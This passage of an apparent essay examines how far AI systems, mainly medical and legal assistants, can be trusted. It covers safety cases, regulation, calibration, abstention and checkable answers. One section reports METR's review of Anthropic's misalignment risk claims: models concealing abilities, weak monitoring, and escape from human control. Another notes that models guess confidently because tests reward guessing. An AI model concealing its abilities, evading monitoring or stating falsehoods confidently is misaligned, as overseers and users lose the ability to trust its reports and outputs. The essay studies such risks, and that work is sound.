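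A further objection is that an opaque system can hide value judgements. If it recommends chemotherapy, the doctor and patient may be unable to tell how it weighed a longer life against more pain. In their original article, Durán and Jongsma proposed that systems rank several suitable treatments and that patients be told about the risks and side effects. This would give patients more choice, but a ranking by expected survival would still favour patients who value survival most.

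Durán and Jongsma had also conceded in the original article that a reliable result justifies a belief but does not, by itself, justify an action. They imagine an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors may both accept the prediction and put safety first, yet one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The accuracy of the prediction does not settle which doctor is right. Véliz and colleagues agree, and add that even a diagnosis may depend on a judgement about what counts as a healthy body.

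Véliz and colleagues' objection about changes over time is harder to answer. They imagine an algorithm that has learned, correctly, that patients who live near a toxic factory are more likely to have severe cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still rates local patients' tumours as more dangerous than they are. Some patients have unnecessary surgery, and nobody notices, because once surgeons have removed a tumour it is hard to know whether it would have caused harm. They think only randomised trials, not the proposed indicators, could reveal the overtreatment.

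Durán and Jongsma do not discuss the factory in their reply, but they say that people can add indicators to the list, so repeated trials could presumably be added. They also say they did not try to rank the indicators, so a hospital gets little guidance if, for example, its experts approve a model that has failed a robustness test.

### Which process has to be reliable?

Reliabilism judges a belief by the process that produced it, but that process can be described in many ways. Someone who recognises a friend across a dark street is using eyesight, which is generally reliable, but she is also identifying a face at night from 50 metres, which generally isn't. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that it arises for language models too, because training, prompts, tools and document searches all allow different descriptions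 of the process.

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant for a child's dose of an antibiotic. One could describe the process as a language model answering questions, as this version of the model answering medical questions, or as this version, with the hospital's prompt and database of guidelines, answering questions about children's doses. Each process has its own error rate. The last rate is the most relevant to the doctor, but there are the fewest past cases from which to estimate it.

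*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) collects evidence that these details matter. When Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed the format of prompts but not their meaning, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Other researchers found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT tested only months apart. A change to the model, its instructions, its document search or its filters can therefore make earlier evidence less relevant.

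A model's error rate also depends on its user's mix of tasks. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one test of reading comprehension and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's tasks resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would be right about 87% of the time. With the opposite mix, it would be right about 59% of the time. The paper accordingly defines reliability relative to a stated kind of failure and a scoring method, rather than as a property of the model alone.

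Zhao proposes making claims about reliability much more specific. In his example, a company wants a language model to handle customers' billing disputes. It would accept a particular version of the service only if testing supported, with 95% confidence, the claim that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The claim would cover a specified group of customers for a limited period, and certain changes to the service would require a new assessment. The threshold is hypothetical, and Zhao presents the method as a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

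Reynolds suggests choosing the description of the process based on what information reaches the system and how it can detect and correct errors. Access to guidelines should help a model with questions that the guidelines answer, but not with questions that require a new measurement from the patient. A good record on the first kind of question would then be weak evidence about how the model will do on the second. Reynolds proposes testing this by giving a system document search and a measurement tool, and comparing how much each helps with the two kinds of question. If document search alone improved answers to both kinds about equally, that would count against the proposal.

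Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that assessments of generative AI should cover the whole workflow around a model. His main example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Some parts of proteins have no stable shape, but the model sometimes predicts a neat, compact one for them. The system therefore produces many candidate structures and ranks them using chemistry-based rules and a separate component trained to predict errors. It also attaches confidence scores to the parts of the selected structure. The developers confirmed on proteins outside the training data that low scores identified the regions without a stable shape. Scientists can then treat those regions with caution, so the workflow can be reliable even though the model still produces false structures.

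This helps answer an objection that Alvarado (2024) raises in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. As Rathkopf summarises it, scientists cannot rely on a system in rigorous work unless they know how and why it fails, and they generally cannot trace a neural network's errors to particular steps in its computation. Rathkopf replies that scientists only need to know when errors tend to occur, and to know enough about the subject to catch them.

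The second requirement limits where his answer applies. In the discharge-letter example, a simple program could reject any drug not in the letter, which would catch invented drugs but not omitted ones. It is much less clear what program could reject a bad legal argument or an unwise treatment plan for a rare disease. Rathkopf says that a reliable workflow may be impossible where people lack well-established knowledge of the subject.

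When a doctor makes the final decision, the doctor is also part of the process. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) proposes assessing people and AI systems together, under a fixed procedure for consulting the system. It counts past cases in which the pair did better than either alone as one indicator of reliability. This indicator is not enough by itself, because if a doctor is right 50% of the time, a model 55% and the pair 60%, the pair is still wrong in two cases out of five. A good average can also hide worse results for some groups of patients, and researchers know little about how long the advantage lasts as people learn and developers update the system.

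### The comparison with an approved drug

London compares the approved uses of an AI system to the conditions for which doctors may prescribe a drug. A trial showing that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults does not show that it treats migraine or is safe for infants. Similarly, evidence that a model can list the drugs named in a letter does not show that it can choose a dose. In both cases, people can have good evidence that something works without knowing why, and they still need to watch for problems after approval.

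But Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin always works by the same mechanism, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Even a model that does not learn during use may be replaced by a new version, and the hospital may change the documents the model searches. A model's answer can also depend on how a doctor words the question, while a pill's effect does not depend on how she words the prescription. Finally, a drug usually has a manageable number of uses to test, but users of a foundation model can invent a new use with every question.

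Véliz and colleagues add that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on people. This is partly an advantage, because developers can add checks to a model. A hospital can also make its model more like an approved drug by keeping the version, instructions and documents unchanged, limiting it to one task, and testing the whole arrangement. The hospital would then lose much of the flexibility that made a foundation model attractive, and it might have to repeat the tests after updating any part.

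## The view that trust belongs to accountable people and institutions

Someone has to test a model, decide whether the results are good enough, and answer for that decision if a patient comes to harm. On the third view, patients should trust these people and the institutions that employ them, and the model is only their tool. Some defenders of the view go further and say that nobody can trust a model at all, however well it works.

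### Whether trusting an AI is a category mistake

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues explain in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023) that, on his view, calling a machine trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like giving a colour to a number.

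The charge depends on a difference between trust and reliance, which the philosopher Katherine Hawley described in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014). On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Hawley imagines someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague who comes to count on the leftovers. If there are none one day, the colleague goes hungry but has no reason to feel betrayed, because nobody had made a commitment to feed them. A commitment need not be a spoken promise, since a pharmacist takes on many by doing the job.

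Hawley was writing about people, but her account also applies to AI. A nurse may rely on a model to flag patients with sepsis, but the model has not committed to doing so. If it misses one, the nurse can feel betrayed only by someone who did make a commitment, such as the company that sold the model for this purpose. Hawley's account is stricter than that of Jacovi and colleagues, who define a contract as a behaviour the user expects, whether or not the model has committed to it.

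Mark Ryan applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He considered three accounts of trust. On the first, trust is a rational estimate of how someone will behave. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance, not trust. The second requires the trusted party to have feelings such as goodwill, and the third requires that others can hold it responsible for what it does. AI meets neither condition. Ryan recommends the term "reliable AI" instead, partly because he fears that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

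Joshua Hatherley reached a similar conclusion in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020). He worried that if AI systems became the real authorities on diagnosis and treatment, patients would have to rely on something they cannot trust, and their relationships with their doctors might suffer even if the diagnoses improved.

Most people don't seem to share the philosophers' sense that "trust" is misused when applied to AI. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence of how people think about AI, which helps predict what they will do, but people can find it natural to say something false.

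Zanotti and colleagues accept that current AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations, but they still defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" as useful. The European guidelines for trustworthy AI set seven requirements, including privacy, fairness, human oversight and accountability. Accuracy falls under just one of them, technical robustness and safety. A program that detects skin cancer might do very well in tests, yet perform worse on dark skin because the data used to train and test it included too few patients with dark skin. It might also leave nobody clearly responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues prefer "trustworthy" to "reliable" because it covers these problems as well as accuracy.

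They therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. In both, the trusted party has to be reliable, but reliability is not enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable. In their example of trust between people, someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie could get distracted, but she has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose, which gives the climber some assurance. With an AI system, the assurance is supposed to come from the values and constraints built into it.

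The comparison is weakest here because Jessie's obligation is her own, while a model's fairness depends on the people who chose its data and decided how to test it. If they chose badly, the patient has a complaint against them, not the software. Zanotti and colleagues give a good reason to assess more than accuracy, but they do not show that a machine can have obligations. For a hospital, the choice of word matters less than whether it hides who made the commitments.

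### Trusting the people around the model

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in her essay *No One Should Trust AI* (2018) that developers should build and document their systems so that others can hold the developers to account. A developer can commit to a level of performance on a particular task. A hospital can commit to using the model only for that task, to training its staff, and to monitoring the results. An outside reviewer can commit to looking for faults and reporting them honestly.

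This view suits the person with the most to lose from a bad decision. A patient in an ambulance can't study a model's test results or check the defibrillator's wiring, but she may still have good reason to trust a hospital that has a duty to check both.

Her trust can even be warranted in the causal sense that Jacovi and colleagues describe, though indirectly. If the model gets worse after an update, the hospital's checks must detect the decline, and the hospital must then fix the model or stop using it. If that happens, the patient was right to trust the hospital, even if she never hears about the problem. But if the checks would have given the same results for a much worse model, her trust doesn't depend on how good the model is.

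### Safety cases

Reviewers need something specific to review, and in several dangerous industries this is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for gaps in it. NHS standards in England have also required both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that deploys it to produce clinical safety cases.

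Consider a hypothetical assistant that reads a nurse's notes in an emergency department and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. At present, the nurses rate 2% of urgent patients too low. The top claim of the safety case might be that nurses who use this version of the assistant, for adults at this hospital, will do so no more often than that. Three sub-claims support it. (All the numbers are invented.)

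- The assistant rarely rates an urgent patient too low. The evidence is a test on the notes of 3,000 past patients who turned out to be urgent, in which it rated 30 of them, or 1%, too low.
- Nurses correct most of these mistakes and seldom introduce new ones. The evidence is a simulation in which the assistant's rating was too low for 50 patients, and nurses corrected 30 of the ratings, or 60%. They almost never lowered a correct rating.
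- The hospital will notice if the assistant gets worse, and can stop using it. Senior nurses re-rate a random sample of patients every week. In a rehearsal with old notes, they noticed when someone had secretly swapped in a worse version, and the department went back to its usual procedure within an hour.

If the assistant rates 1% of urgent patients too low and nurses miss 40% of those mistakes, about 0.4% of urgent patients will end up with too low a rating. That is well below 2%, but a reviewer should ask whether both rates will stay the same in use. If the assistant rated 6% of new urgent patients too low and nurses still missed 40% of the mistakes, 2.4% would end up with too low a rating, and the top claim would be false. The 50 mistakes in the simulation may also have been easier to spot than real ones. For example, nurses and the assistant might both overlook a heart attack in someone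 who complains only of tiredness.

Most of the evidence in this example concerns reliability. If researchers had found out how the assistant reaches its ratings, the safety case could include those findings too. A safety case still needs the evidence that the first two views call for, but it makes someone responsible for assembling that evidence and lets critics see which facts support each conclusion.

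A safety case can also be paperwork that nobody reads critically. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a formality. He blamed the manufacturer, the Ministry of Defence and the company that was supposed to provide independent advice.

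### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers have started to publish arguments of this kind about their most advanced models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The section rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in certain cases even if a model were misaligned. The report concerns catastrophes, not everyday mistakes in hospitals, but it is a good test of whether outsiders can check what a developer says about its own models.

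Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well.

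They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. This is a serious criticism, because a reassuring report is good evidence only if a more dangerous model would have led to a less reassuring one. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, that reason will weaken as they improve.

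Anthropic removed some examples from the public version of its report. METR saw those examples and, because of them, thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring.

The reviewers also had limited information. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. Still, one published review doesn't show how a company would treat a more damaging one.

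Anthropic gave METR much more access for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

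An earlier review shows that outsiders can find flaws in a company's argument and add evidence of their own. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the company's survey of its own staff was too small to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

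Reviewers also lack agreed standards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI developers, because they do not make standardised claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's eight claims have a clear structure, but in several, Anthropic only calls something "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and it is hard to say what evidence would refute them. The triage claim is easier to check, because a hospital can count how often nurses rate urgent patients too low.

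### What the law requires

The law can turn some of these voluntary commitments into duties. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for high-risk uses of AI, which include emergency triage, credit scoring, hiring and helping judges to research and apply the law. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI systems that count as medical devices, but its rules do not cover courts or banks.

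| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA, medical devices that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. | Before selling a device, manufacturers must usually show that it is safe and effective, or about as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. |
| Transparency | Instructions must cover the system's purpose, its limitations and foreseeable risks. The system must also keep logs. | Labels must state the intended use and give adequate directions. Non-binding guidance recommends more detail about the model and its performance. |
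| Human oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Deployers must give this job to competent, trained staff. | No general rule requires it. The FDA considers how people will use a device when it reviews one. |

The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under that agreement, the duties in the table did not yet bind anyone at the end of 2026. Some other parts of the Act did apply, as did existing EU law on medical devices and data protection. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to companies that build on them,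 and developers of the most capable models have also had to assess and reduce serious risks.

Even when the high-risk duties take effect, the Act will not set a minimum accuracy for triage assistants. Developers will assess their own compliance for most of the uses it lists. The law will require them to document their claims and keep records, which a regulator or court can check later.

In 2026, the FDA already required manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and generally to get a new review before making a significant change. Manufacturers could avoid repeated reviews if the FDA had approved a plan for the changes in advance, an option that could help with a model that its developer updates often.

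Some medical software is outside the FDA's authority. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals and meets other conditions. One condition is that the software must be intended to let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that professionals do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to this exemption, including for some software that offers a single recommendation instead of several options. Because the condition concerns the software's intended use, the software could still be exempt even if a doctor accepted every recommendation without reading the reasons.

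### Whether accountability is evidence of reliability

Holding an institution accountable for harm does not show that its model was reliable. If a hospital pays compensation after a patient dies, the payment does not improve the advice the model gave. A company might accept full responsibility for a dangerous model because it is overconfident, or because it expects the profits to exceed the damages. A patient may be safer with a reliable model from a company that nobody can sue than with an unreliable one from a company that always pays.

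Defenders of the institutional view reply that people behave differently when they expect to answer for the results. A company that will have to pay for mistakes has a reason to look for them early. The strength of that reason depends on how often the company gets caught and who is liable in practice. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would prevent harm for which the company would owe $10 million. If every injured patient found out what had gone wrong and claimed, running the test would save the company $8 million. If only one in ten did, the company would expect to pay $1 million in damages, so skipping the test would be cheaper. Injured patients often don't claim, because they may not know that a doctor used a model, let alone that it was wrong.

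The better reply is that accountability can begin before anyone is harmed. A regulator can demand a safety case before a hospital uses the model, and an outside reviewer can look for flaws in its argument. This largely answers the objection, but the patient's trust now depends on the quality of the evidence in the safety case, which has to come from tests or from an understanding of the model. Institutions decide who gathers that evidence, who gets to see it and what happens if it is bad, but they cannot make up for missing evidence.

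A hospital that relies on a reviewer can also ask for the reviewer's own record, including how many systems the reviewer has rejected. The hospital could also give the reviewer a model with a planted flaw and see whether the reviewer notices it.

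## The view that each answer should be judged on its own

Even if a hospital has chosen its model well and a reviewer has approved the safety case, a doctor still has to decide what to do with each answer. People who hold the fourth view argue that she does not need to trust the model in general, as long as she knows which answers to accept, which to check and which to discard.

She can't learn this from a model's overall accuracy alone. She also has to know which kinds of cases it gets wrong, as with the model that was usually right about adults and usually wrong about children.

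### When an answer is worth checking

Whether to check an answer depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of a check, and d the share of wrong answers that a check catches. Accepting the answer unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Checking it costs c and still leaves the errors that the check misses, for a total of c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L. Checking is therefore better when

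d × (1 − p) × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses a model to find the cancellation deadline in each of its contracts. An answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong one costs $10,000, so the expected loss from an unchecked answer is $200. A paralegal can check an answer for $50 and catches 80% of the errors. The check reduces the expected loss by $160, for a net gain of $110. Skipping it makes sense only if the chance of an error is below 50 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 0.625%.

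The company could also discard the answer. With the check, each answer costs $90 on average, $50 for the paralegal and $40 for the errors she misses. If she could find the deadline herself for less, including the cost of her own mistakes, the company would save money by not using the model.

The rule assumes that the paralegal can correct an error at no extra cost and never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It treats all wrong answers as equally expensive, so it overstates the value of a check that catches mostly trivial errors. It also converts harm into money and adds it up regardless of who suffers it. A hospital that skips a check saves the $50, but the patient bears most of the loss if the answer is wrong.

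Above all, the rule assumes that the company knows p. If the company believes an answer is 99.5% likely to be right when the true figure is 98%, it will skip a check that would have left it $110 better off.

Knowing p for each answer is much more useful than knowing only the average. Suppose the company receives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Two are among 900 standard contracts, and the other 18 are among 100 unusual ones. Checking everything costs $50,000 and leaves four errors, for a total of $90,000. Checking only the unusual contracts costs $5,000 and leaves 5.6 errors on average, for a total of $61,000. The company saves $29,000 by knowing where the errors are likely to be.

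### Calibration

One possible source for p is the model itself. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a language model's confidence: the probability it assigns to each word it produces, a stated figure such as "80% sure", and hedging or declining to answer. The three can conflict, and most users see only the text. Word probabilities are also hard to interpret for long answers. There may be thousands of ways to phrase the same advice, so each phrasing can have a low probability even if the advice is almost certainly right.

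A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 78 of them are right, it is overconfident by 12 percentage points. This can change what a user should do. Suppose a wrong answer would cost $400 and a $50 check catches 80% of errors. A user who believes the 90% figure will expect the check to save $32 per answer and will not spend $50 on it, but the check would actually save about $70.

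Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, ignoring their signs and giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

The ECE for the 100 answers alone is 0.12. Suppose the same model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence, and 177 of them, or 59%, are right. The ECE for all 400 is (100/400) × 0.12 + (300/400) × 0.01, or 0.0375. This overall figure is small even though the gap is still 0.12 for the high-confidence answers, which people are most likely to accept unchecked.

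A model can also have a perfect ECE without helping users sort right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is zero. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that constant confidence gives right and wrong answers identical scores, so users can't use the scores to choose which answers to check. Another model might give 99% confidence for half of its answers and 61% for the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. It is also right 80% of the time overall and perfectly calibrated, but its users can concentrate their checking on the 61% group.

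Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the AUC, the statistic Caruana's team used for pneumonia risk. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 80% confidence has an AUC of 0.5, and the one that gives 99% or 61% has an AUC of about 0.8. A model with a high AUC can still give inaccurate confidence figures, because adding ten points to every figure would leave the AUC unchanged.

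The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The constant model scores 0.16 and the more informative one about 0.12.

### How well calibrated language models are

Some models can state their confidence about as well as a person, at least on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 such questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked for a probability with each answer. Some needed only careful arithmetic, while others had answers that were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. One human volunteer,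 with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models in the test. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, matched the best Brier score to three decimal places. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that it was not the best calibrated, but so small a gap is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge. The five poor scores are stronger evidence, since several of those models were reasonably accurate. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, were not in the test.

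Training can improve calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports an experiment in which training a model to state its confidence cut its expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. Its accuracy hardly changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%, so it was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time, but it now gave most of its wrong answers with low confidence. Its Brier score after training was 0.166, where lower is better. Stating 36% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.23, so the model's stated confidence had become useful for sorting right answers from wrong ones.

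The usual training of chatbots, by contrast, seems to worsen their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before it was trained on human feedback and less so afterwards. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They present this as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. A hospital that wants to use a model's stated confidence may therefore have to measure the model's calibration itself.

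Judging each answer on its own is hardest for free-text answers, which are mostly what hospitals and law firms want. If a treatment plan contains ten recommendations and one is wrong, it is unclear whether the plan counts as right, or which part a confidence of 90% applies to. Even a well-calibrated figure helps only if users interpret it correctly.

### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain, for example by saying that it does not know. This usually prevents some errors but also some right answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

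| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

On 100 questions, a user of gpt-5-thinking-mini would get two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones than a user of o4-mini. This makes o4-mini far worse for almost any serious purpose, even though its accuracy is higher. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so abstaining on the others did not make its answers safe to accept.

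Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, compared two Anthropic models in September and found that Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% of questions and Claude Fable 5 on 65.4%. The newer model also declined less often on questions it could not answer correctly. The company's figures imply that the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the two models scored the same. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good, Fable 5 would be the better choice.

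A low rate of wrong answers is not enough either. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, however few it gets right. In the October 2026 version, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, at about 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall score, with 79% of its answers right and about 12% wrong.

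Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state plausible falsehoods partly because common tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Under the usual grading, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right is worth making.

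"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence target, t, and give one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, the deduction is three points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. At 70% it would expect to lose 0.2 points, so it should abstain. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. A model has what the paper calls behavioural calibration if it answers above the target and abstains below it, whatever the target is. Testers can check for this by changing t and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

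The arithmetic gives developers who want high scores a reason to prefer models that guess, but it does not show how much of the guessing in current models results from that incentive. Changing the scoring also helps only if the penalty for wrong answers is large enough. With a one-point deduction, as in AA-Omniscience, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, so it should still answer when it is 60% sure. That may be acceptable in a quiz but not when choosing a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but think this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on how the model is used. They also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad.

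### Answers that people can check cheaply

A company hardly needs to know p if checking is cheap and thorough. Suppose the paralegal's check of the cancellation deadline cost $1 and caught 99% of errors. The company should then check any answer less than about 99.99% likely to be right. It could use even a fairly unreliable model, because few of the model's errors would get through.

Some kinds of output can nearly be judged on their own. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Programmers can run code against tests, which catch errors only in the situations they cover. A lawyer can look up a quotation in minutes. But a doctor may have to wait five years to find out whether a five-year prognosis was right. A legal strategy may never be properly tested,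 because the client can try only one and cannot compare its result with what the others would have achieved.

Fok and Weld use this difference to account for why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. They argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI system's advice only to the extent that it makes the advice easier to check. In their main example, a system says whether there is a route through a maze. Without an explanation, the user must solve the maze or accept the answer without checking it. If the system draws the route, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science also have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

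The same type of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may have called the film terrible elsewhere. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the system even if the answer is wrong.

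Fok and Weld compared the results for 29 decision tasks from earlier studies to see when a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. In 21 tasks, the explanations did not let people check the system's answer, and the pair did not do better than both. In five, the explanations allowed checking, and the pair did better than either alone. In the other three, the pair also did better than either alone, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern closely fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, after the studies' results had been published.

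On this view, whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters little for a single decision. A route through the maze is just as useful if the system found it by another method and drew it afterwards. This limits the arguments of Rudin and others who want to understand the model itself. Fok and Weld make the claim only about individual decisions, and they accept that faithful explanations can help developers find faults in a model and help auditors examine it.

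On this view, even a poor model can be useful. In one hypothetical example, a system identifies images correctly only 10% of the time, but users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%.

Checks are rarely that easy, and people may not act on what they find. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and shows which have support in the papers. They had 26 researchers edit AI-written text with it and with an ordinary interface that only gave citations. The researchers trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they did not change its text significantly more. Checking was still laborious, the researchers were short of time, and the extra detail cluttered the screen. Editing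 is an imperfect measure of reliance, since someone who checks a claim and finds it correct has no reason to change it.

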